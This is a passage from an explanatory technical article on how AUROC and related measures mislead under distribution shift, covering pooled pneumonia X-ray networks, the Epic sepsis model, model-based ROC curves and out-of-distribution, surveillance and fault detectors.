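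| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on NIH images had an AUC 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and the network trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai. Both also did slightly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so chance could explain those differences. The network trained on images from both hospitals had the largest drop, from an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images to 0.815 in Indiana.

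To imitate a screening programme, the researchers chose a threshold for each test set that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, the Mount Sinai network had an FPR of 57% at Mount Sinai and 91% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain, because with only 39 positives the threshold depends on the one or two that score lowest. But it shows that a network with an AUROC of 0.756 can have a very high FPR when the threshold is set to catch nearly all cases.

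The researchers reset the threshold for each hospital, so these figures do not measure how well a threshold chosen at one hospital would work at another. The networks' predicted probabilities suggest it would have worked poorly. On a plot of observed against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

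### Recognising the hospital

The network trained on images from both hospitals had a much higher AUROC on the pooled images than on the images from either hospital alone. Zech and colleagues suspected that it was using an image's origin to predict pneumonia, since a Mount Sinai image was almost 30 times as likely to show pneumonia as an NIH one.

The researchers first checked whether the images revealed which hospital system they came from. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

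They then tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia would use the clue. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and they varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
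| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network's AUROC in Indiana differed from its AUROC at the training hospitals by no more than chance would explain. The more informative the hospital was, the better the network did at the training hospitals. The Indiana results are also weak evidence that a network learns less about lungs when it can use the hospital to predict pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

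### How pooling inflates the area

A score with no medical content can have a fairly high AUROC on pooled data. Suppose two sites each test 1,000 patients, of whom 30% are ill at site A and 1% at site B. The score is 1 for everyone at A and 0 for everyone at B, so it can't distinguish ill from healthy patients within either site. Pooling the sites gives 310 ill and 1,690 healthy patients, who form 523,900 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient has the higher score in 297,000 pairs and the same score in 219,900. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is about 0.78.

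| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | ill patient scores higher |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | tie |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | healthy patient scores higher |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

(297,000 + ½ × 219,900) / 523,900 = 0.78.

For two sites of equal size with prevalences a and b, where a is the higher, the same calculation gives

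AUROC = ½ + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b)).

With prevalences of 9.9% and 0.1% at two hospitals, as in the most lopsided cohorts above, a score that depended only on the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.76. In the original pneumonia data, Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled test images only by the average prevalence at each hospital and got an AUC of 0.861, well above the 0.802 that a network trained and tested at Mount Sinai got from the images.

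### Pairs within a hospital and pairs between hospitals

The remedy is to separate the pairs. As *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* explains, one cannot get the AUROC of a whole dataset by averaging the AUROCs of its parts, because the whole also contains pairs whose members come from different parts. But the AUROC is a simple average over pairs, so it splits exactly:

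AUROC = w × (AUROC within sites) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between sites),

where w is the share of positive-negative pairs that come from the same site. In the two-site example, w is 42%. The AUROC is 0.50 within sites and 0.98 between them, which combine to give 0.78.

The published pneumonia figures are enough to estimate this split roughly. If prevalence in the test sets was about the same as in the full data, both patients came from the same hospital in a quarter of the pooled pairs. Weighting 0.805 and 0.733 by their numbers of pairs gives an AUROC of 0.79 within hospitals. For the pooled AUROC to be 0.931, the AUROC between hospitals must have been about 0.98. The network therefore did no better on pairs from different hospitals than ranking by hospital alone, which also gives about 0.98 because the ill patient is from Mount Sinai in nearly all of those pairs.

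Compared with 0.79, the network's AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana shows no loss, and it is the highest of the three networks' AUROCs there. It looks like a serious loss only when compared with the pooled figure of 0.931, which exaggerated what the network could do.

Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose the scores at site A follow N(0, 1) for the healthy and N(2, 1) for the ill, and a different scanner at site B adds 2 to every score. The AUROC is 0.92 within each site, but ill patients at A score about the same as healthy patients at B, and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.68. A low AUROC between sites is a useful warning, because a threshold that suits A would raise far too many false alarms at B.

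The AUROC within sites is the relevant measure for a radiologist deciding which of one hospital's patients to examine first, because the radiologist never has to rank them against patients from another hospital. A company that wants to set a single threshold for all its customers also needs a given score to indicate the same risk at every hospital.

The researchers found that a network could also tell apart departments within one hospital, separating Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Knowing the department would have helped little in predicting pneumonia, because prevalence was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department. A score based only on the department would have an AUROC of about 0.51. The problem could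 be bigger at a hospital that keeps one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients, because prevalence may differ more between those groups.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and is often hard to recognise at first. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

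Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. They counted an alarm whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

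| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The TPR was 33% and the FPR 17%. Alarms occurred in 18% of hospital stays, and 12% of those alarms were correct, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They would already have been treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time.

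The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both the move to a new hospital and a change in what counted as a positive. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the change in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after the clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

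The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has just given a patient antibiotics probably already suspects infection, so the score can rise without giving the doctor new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. The model did no better than chance on those data.

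Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in the NIH data already had the chest tube that treats the condition, so a network might learn to detect the tube. Testing at another hospital would not necessarily expose this, since doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes. The network could have a high AUROC at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need to be diagnosed.

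### The second version, and fixed thresholds

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to the updated version. The old version kept running in the background, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The updated version did better at every site. Even when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or certain tests, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90.

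For a fair comparison between sites, they looked up the threshold that gave a TPR of 60% at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a TPR of 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| FPR at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Correct alarms | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

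All four AUROCs are respectable, but a score of 20 would raise an alarm only at Michigan. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. However, each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the detectors differed slightly and the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving a threshold between hospitals.

The table also shows that prevalence only partly determines a hospital's workload. Alarms were more reliable at MetroHealth than at Michigan because the FPR was much lower. This outweighed the effect of prevalence, since sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would make alarms less reliable.

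In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients*, a 2026 study of lung cancer deaths in Dhaka, researchers repeatedly built a prediction model from three hospitals' patients and tested it on a fourth. They used the same threshold each time, predicting death when the estimated risk exceeded 50%.

| | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals, tested on the same patients | 0.769 | 63% | 23% |
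| Each hospital in turn, tested on a model built without it | 0.753 | 61% | 23% |

(The FPRs were calculated from the published accuracy and TPR.) Here the threshold transferred well on average, but the hospitals were all in one city, and a combined FPR can average a high rate at one hospital with a low rate at another. The AUROC of 0.753 also pools patients across hospitals, so some of the pairs it compares have a positive case from one hospital and a negative case from another.

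Another 2026 study, *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, shows why researchers should report results at a fixed threshold as well as AUROC. Its models predict which patients with septic shock will soon stabilise after starting drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose each model's threshold on its training data and applied it unchanged to eICU, a database from many US hospitals. Two of the models had almost identical AUROCs there, 0.730 and 0.728. At their fixed thresholds, one identified 47% of the patients who stabilised, with an FPR of 20%, and the other 34%, with an FPR of 14%.

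### Harder patients or a worse model

Validations of the original Epic model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. To find out why the results varied, researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

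If so, the AUROC could fall at such a hospital even though the model's predictions are just as accurate. It can also fall because the relationship between the inputs and the disease has changed, making the predictions wrong. Correcting the model will not help in the first case, where the hospital needs new information about its patients, such as another blood test.

Vergouwe and colleagues (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmarks to separate the two explanations. The researcher runs the old model on every patient at the new hospital, then simulates each patient's outcome using the predicted risk as the probability of illness. A patient with a risk of 0.9, for example, becomes ill in about nine out of ten simulations. The average AUROC over many simulations is the value expected at this hospital if every predicted risk were correct. The drop from the original AUROC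 to this benchmark is the effect of case mix, and any further drop to the AUROC measured with real outcomes suggests errors in the model.

Refitting the model to the new hospital's data provides another benchmark by showing how well the same inputs could work there with the right weights.

### The model-based ROC curve

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, extended this idea from the area to the whole curve and replaced the simulated outcomes with a formula. Each patient counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a positive and 0.1 of a negative. At each threshold, the expected rates are

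TPR = (sum of risks above the threshold) / (sum of all risks)

FPR = (sum of 1 − risk above the threshold) / (sum of 1 − risk for all patients).

In the earlier example of two towns, a detector sorted people into groups with risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and its AUROC was 0.88 in the first town. In the second town, 10 of every 100 people are in the low group, 80 in the medium group and 10 in the high group. The detector therefore predicts 1 + 40 + 9 = 50 ill people and 50 healthy ones.

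| Groups that raise an alarm | Expected TPR | Expected FPR |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9/50 = 18% | 1/50 = 2% |
| High and medium | 49/50 = 98% | 41/50 = 82% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A researcher can calculate the area under this model-based curve, 0.64, before anyone in the second town has a diagnosis. If the diagnoses then show that the true risks are 20%, 50% and 80%, the actual AUROC is 0.61. Case mix accounts for 0.24 of the total drop of about 0.28, and the model's errors account for 0.04.

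Sadatsafavi and colleagues use an example with one input, X, which follows N(0, 1) in the original population. The risk of disease is 1/(1 + e^(−X)), and the model predicts it correctly. They then vary the spread of X, its relationship to the disease, or both.

| New population | Actual AUROC | Area under the model-based curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| X varies half as much | 0.641 | 0.641 |
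| X has half its old effect on the log-odds | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The AUROC falls to the same value in the two middle rows, but for different reasons. In one, X varies less, so the patients are more alike, and the predictions are still right. In the other, X has less effect, so the predictions are too extreme even though the patients vary as much as before. The model-based curve moves only in the first case, so comparing it with the actual curve shows which case applies.

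Correcting the predictions would not restore the lost AUROC in either case. When the effect of X is halved, a refitted model gives more moderate probabilities but ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUROC is still 0.641. The refitting benchmark of Vergouwe and colleagues shows this. In a model with several inputs, refitting can change the ranking, and the benchmark shows whether the improvement would justify the effort.

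The method also worked as intended on real data. The researchers built models of flare-ups in chronic lung disease from a trial with 1,074 patients and tested them on another with 832. For flare-ups of any kind, the actual curve was lower in the second trial than in the first, but the model-based curve was nearly the same. Case mix therefore did not explain the drop, and a separate check confirmed that the model overestimated the risk. For severe flare-ups, the AUROC was 0.69 in both trials and the area under the model-based curve was 0.71, with no clear sign of error.

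Unlike the ordinary ROC curve, the model-based curve treats the scores as probabilities, so it depends on their scale and can detect some errors that the AUROC misses. In simulations, the researchers found that it can still miss an error that multiplies every patient's odds by about the same factor. They therefore also compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who are ill. They prove that a model that passes both checks exactly in the whole population is calibrated at every level of risk.

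A difference between the curves doesn't show whether the patients or the model changed, because the method accounts for differences between patients only through the model's predictions. For example, many patients on a cancer ward may have fever and low blood pressure caused by their treatment, which makes those signs weaker evidence of sepsis there. If a sepsis model has no information about the treatment, the model-based curve would lie above the actual one. It would be correct to attribute this gap to an error in the model, as the method does, but a doctor on the ward would also be right to say that the patients were harder to diagnose.

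## Detectors of unfamiliar and abnormal inputs, 2017 to 2026

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of ten answers for every picture, even a picture of something else. Out-of-distribution detection adds a second score that should be high when an input is unlike the training data, so the system can pass the case to a person instead of guessing. These detectors are meant to warn of distribution shift, but researchers usually judge them by an ROC curve, which describes only one pair of score distributions.

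### Choosing what counts as unfamiliar

The simplest such score comes from the classifier itself. Most classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns their raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated an input as suspicious when the largest of these probabilities was low. That probability is a poor guide on its own, since their classifier of handwritten digits was on average 91% confident about images of random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking images by confidence still separated digits from noise well.

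They measured the ranking by AUROC, using the classifier's ordinary test images as the familiar inputs and images from other datasets, or random noise, as the unfamiliar ones. They counted the familiar images as the positives, but noted that the AUROC is the same if the unfamiliar images are the positives and the scores are reversed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets in this way, where earlier studies had often relied on proprietary or low-quality data. The digit classifier's results were as follows.

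| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.99 |
| Other handwritten characters | 0.96 |
| Black-and-white photographs | 0.95 |
| Gaussian random noise | 0.90 |
| Printed characters | 0.85 |

The gap was larger for a program that labels parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. Its AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

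None of these values is the detector's general AUROC, because an ROC curve needs a distribution of scores for each class, and one class here is everything that is not a handwritten digit. That class has no distribution until a researcher picks a dataset to represent it. The AUROC then measures how well the detector recognizes that shift, but users want warnings about shifts that nobody foresaw. A radar receiver also has a different ROC curve for each signal power, but an engineer can at least rank signal powers and find the weakest one that matters.

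Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that the outliers used to develop a detector may differ from those that occur in use, and that tests with only two datasets can give optimistic results. They proposed using three datasets, so that a detector tuned on one kind of unfamiliar input is tested on another.

*In or Out?* (2023) adds 17 simple tests, each with 400 artificial images that any good detector should flag. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images. Some detectors flag most single-colour images but miss all-black ones, which a camera with a covered lens might produce. The paper recommends reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over many datasets could hide this weakness.

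### Two meanings of FPR at 95% TPR

Most papers also report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, often written FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a detector called ODIN, which lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Familiar images were the positives, so a TPR of 95% meant that 95% of familiar images passed without an alarm, and the FPR was the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. If unfamiliar images are the positives instead, the same result is a rise in TPR from 65.3% to 95.7% at an FPR of 5%.

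Other papers take the unfamiliar images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out the mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. One of their simulated detectors, with an AUROC of 0.85, has an FPR95 of 46% by this definition and 80% by Liang's. Both definitions were still in use in May 2026, when *What Information Matters?* counted familiar inputs that raise an alarm and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counted unfamiliar inputs that pass.

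The definitions also differ in the data needed to set the threshold. A user can set a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images using only familiar images, and it stays the same whatever arrives later. Catching 95% of unfamiliar images requires a sample of them, and the threshold changes with every new dataset.

Like the AUROC, the FPR95 depends on which unfamiliar dataset is used. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports ODIN's results on six unfamiliar datasets. The familiar dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC ranges from 0.82 to 0.95 and the FPR95 from 24% to 77%. The average FPR95 is 64%, but it would be 72% without the easiest dataset.

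### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also objected that neither measure reflects the width of the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of 1 means only that at least one threshold separates the two groups. If the gap is narrow, a small error in the threshold causes many false alarms or misses. In practice, someone has to choose a single threshold without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive, so the researchers prefer detectors that leave a wide gap.

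They measure this by plotting the FPR and the miss rate, 1 − TPR, against the threshold t. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is the average of the two areas:

AUTC = ½ × [∫ FPR(t) dt + ∫ (1 − TPR(t)) dt],

with t running from 0 to 1. All scores must lie in that range. A detector that gives every familiar input 0 and every unfamiliar input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that cannot tell them apart has an AUTC of 0.5. Two of their simulated detectors both have an AUROC of 1, but the one with the wide gap has an AUTC of 0.05 and the other 0.43.

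The formula can be simplified. A familiar input with score s counts as a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to s, so it adds a length of s to the first area, and the whole area equals the average familiar score, m₀. By the same reasoning, the second area is 1 minus the average unfamiliar score, m₁. Therefore

AUTC = (1 + m₀ − m₁) / 2.

The measure depends only on the difference between two averages. It takes no direct account of how much the scores overlap.

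Rescaling the scores can change this difference greatly without changing the ROC curve. In the earlier Gaussian detector, the scores follow N(0, 1) for negatives and N(2, 1) for positives. Converting each score x to Φ(k(x − 1)) puts it between 0 and 1, and a larger k pushes the scores towards those two ends without changing their order.

| k | Average familiar score | Average unfamiliar score | AUTC | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
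|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 37% |

Judged by the AUTC, the detector in the first row is close to useless and the one in the last row is good, but they make identical decisions if the user converts the threshold along with the scores. A developer could therefore improve a detector's AUTC without making it better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

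The AUTC also misses the shift that causes a pure operating-point failure. Suppose familiar inputs score between 0.15 and 0.25, unfamiliar ones score between 0.65 and 0.75, and the threshold is 0.3. If a new camera adds 0.2 to every score, every familiar image raises an alarm. But the average familiar and unfamiliar scores rise by the same amount, so the AUTC stays at 0.25, just as the AUROC stays at 1. The separate areas for false alarms and misses do reveal the change, since the false-alarm area doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting both areas, though their reason is that false alarms and misses may not be equally serious.

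They acknowledge that the AUTC changes under rescaling and that it must accompany results at a fixed threshold. Their comparison of ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to take account of an input's distance from the training data, shows why the fixed-threshold results matter more. CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, and they used one threshold for each detector, which gave an FPR of 5%.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | AUTC | Missed at an FPR of 5% |
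|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4% |
| ODIN | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.979 | 0.352 | 11% |
| ODIN | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.899 | 0.404 | 51% |
| SNGP | Objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14% |
| SNGP | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.991 | 0.161 | 5% |
| SNGP | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5% |

On the TinyImageNet objects, the AUTC favours SNGP, although SNGP misses three times as many unfamiliar images as ODIN. The AUROC ranks the two correctly there. Within each detector, the AUTC puts the three datasets in the same order as the AUROC, so it adds little. The last column is more informative because it shows that ODIN, with the same threshold, misses 4% of one kind of unfamiliar image and half of another, the house numbers. A separate threshold for the house numbers, chosen to make both error rates equal, would have lowered that figure to 18.5%.

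The AUTC has had some uptake. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, a 2025 study of arc welding, describes it alongside the AUROC and FPR95. The researchers' advice to fix one threshold in advance, using familiar data or a separate set of unfamiliar data, is better supported than the AUTC.

### Catching the classifier's mistakes

A different criticism concerns what counts as a positive. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, note that most papers on out-of-distribution detection say they want to prevent silent errors by a classifier, but then test whether the detector can tell two datasets apart. Suppose a classifier distinguishes apes from bears. If it mistakes a familiar kind of ape for a bear, the usual test penalises a detector that raises an alarm, because the image is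 familiar. If it correctly recognises an ape of a kind it has never seen, researchers can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but it is much clearer whether the classifier was right.

They therefore built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that judges each score by how well it detects the classifier's errors. It covers six datasets and several kinds of shift, including corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible shares of inputs to accept, with the highest-confidence inputs accepted first. An input from a new class always counts as an error, because the classifier cannot label it correctly.

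No published method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of shifts. The next table compares that baseline with a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The classifier is a vision transformer (a type of neural network) trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For the row on new subtypes, the researchers grouped these classes into broader ones and left one class in each group out of training. Lower values are better.

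| Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score helps with two of the three sets of new classes, the kind of shift that out-of-distribution papers normally test. It does worse on new subtypes and corrupted images, which Jaeger and colleagues consider more realistic. A developer who looked only at new classes could easily pick the worse score for a system that will mostly receive blurred or noisy images.

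Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that softmax scores measure uncertainty and distance scores measure how unusual an image's features are, but that neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier may be unsure about a blurred image of an ape, while a new kind of animal may have features it cannot distinguish from a bear's. Larger models and training on sample outliers do not remove the resulting errors. These errors are a serious problem when the goal is to detect a new population. Uncertainty is a reasonable measure for catching a classifier's mistakes, although it misses confident ones, such as labelling the new animal a bear.

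An ordinary AUROC can also measure how well a method catches errors, with the classifier's errors as positives. Jaeger and colleagues reject this because some methods change the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, reports a flaw in the AURC too. Suppose one of 20 predictions is wrong. The AURC is 0.0025 if that prediction is the least confident and 0.18, or 72 times as high, if it is the most confident. Because confident errors count so heavily, the AURC can improve even when accuracy and the ranking of errors both get worse.

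Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. If A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the AUROC for catching its errors,

AUGRC = (1 − R) × A × (1 − A) + ½ (1 − A)².

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 1.9%. One with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 2.8%, so it lets more errors through on average despite its better AUROC. Switching from the AURC to the AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

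Neither measure removes the dependence on the chosen shift. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests a monitor that reads a robot controller's internal activity for signs that the robot is about to fail. The monitor's AUROC was 0.972 when a black rectangle blocked part of the camera image, as in training, but 0.689 when the image jittered. Even the 0.972 may be inflated, because training and test runs began from the same positions. The monitor also gave 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed run when its threshold was set so that about 5% of steps in those runs exceeded it.

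### Surveillance cameras

Some detectors do not accompany a classifier whose errors could be counted. A surveillance system, for example, may only have to flag unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath. Researchers typically train these systems on normal footage from one camera and test them on other footage from the same camera, and they often report an AUROC above 0.85.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested how well detectors of abnormal video frames work with a different camera, using four video datasets and four general-purpose image networks. The detectors scored each frame by its distance from the five most similar normal frames. For DINOv2, the network with the best average within a single dataset, the average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal frames came from the same dataset as the test frames and 0.499 when they came from another.

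| Tested on | Normal frames from Ped1 | Normal frames from Ped2 | Normal frames from Avenue | Normal frames from ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.462 | 0.540 |
| Ped2 | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| Avenue | 0.436 | 0.391 | 0.625 | 0.486 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.498 | 0.686 |

Across all four networks, 28 of the 48 cross-dataset values are below 0.5, and the lowest is 0.340. The other 20 are above 0.5, and one reaches 0.714, so Rashidi's description of the cross-dataset values as at or below chance is too strong. The values also depend on which dataset supplies the normal frames. With DINOv2, using normal frames from ShanghaiTech works fairly well for Ped2, but using those from Ped2 puts ShanghaiTech's frames in roughly the wrong order.

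Rashidi suggests that a new background makes normal frames look abnormal, but this cannot fully explain the fall in AUROC to 0.5. Both the normal and the abnormal test frames come from the new camera, so if its background raised all their scores equally, the AUROC would not change. At 0.5, the scores rank abnormal frames above normal ones no better than chance, and a new threshold cannot fix that. The distance measure does not explain the fall either, because on three of the datasets the AUROC with a Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.704 to 0.497, almost the same drop as with the original method.

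Rashidi also set the threshold to catch 90% of abnormal frames in each test. At ten frames a second, the detector raised about 26,400 false alarms an hour on its own dataset and 32,500 on others. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so these are FPRs of about 73% and 90% if every frame is normal. The first rate is already poor, and the second is no better than flagging 90% of frames at random. A real system would merge neighbouring frames into one alert, so a guard would see fewer alarms.

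The audit shows that a good result on one camera is no evidence of a good result on another, and Rashidi notes that researchers rarely test this. It does not establish that the best published systems would also fall to chance, because its detector was deliberately simple. The detector processed single frames, used networks not trained for the task, and started from a lower AUROC than those systems.

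### A score that rises without a fault

A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by responding to something other than the abnormality. Pooling X-rays from different hospitals let a network raise its AUROC by recognising where each X-ray came from. Elapsed time can have the same effect when a detector monitors a process.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) studied detectors that monitor a program landing a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and a fault began at step 166. The nine kinds of fault included noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft moved. The obvious way to evaluate a detector is to count the steps after the fault begins as positives and the earlier steps as negatives. Evaluated this way, a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of movement drift apart, had an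 average AUROC of 0.901.

The researchers then scored runs with no fault, still labelling every step from 166 onwards as positive. A detector that responds only to faults should have an AUROC near 0.5 on these runs, but the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.812. Its score tends to rise during a normal landing, so later steps outrank earlier ones whether or not there is a fault. A detector that counted the steps would have an AUROC of 1 on runs with or without a fault.

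To remove the effect of time, they compared each step of a faulty run with the same step of an undisturbed run that had the same starting conditions. A detector that only counted steps would then have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would give both runs identical scores. The table also includes PEDM, a detector that predicts the craft's next state and raises its score when the prediction is wrong.

| Comparison | Lyapunov divergence | PEDM |
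|---|---|---|
| Later and earlier steps, no fault | 0.812 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Later and earlier steps, with fault | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Faulty and undisturbed runs, same steps | 0.539 | 0.874 |

The Lyapunov detector loses almost all of its apparent skill, while PEDM keeps most of its own. The benchmark also includes a simpler correction, which subtracts the AUROC on undisturbed runs from the original AUROC and adds 0.5. This can be unfair to a good detector. One that ranked every faulty step correctly but had an AUROC of 0.67 on undisturbed runs would drop from 1 to 0.83.

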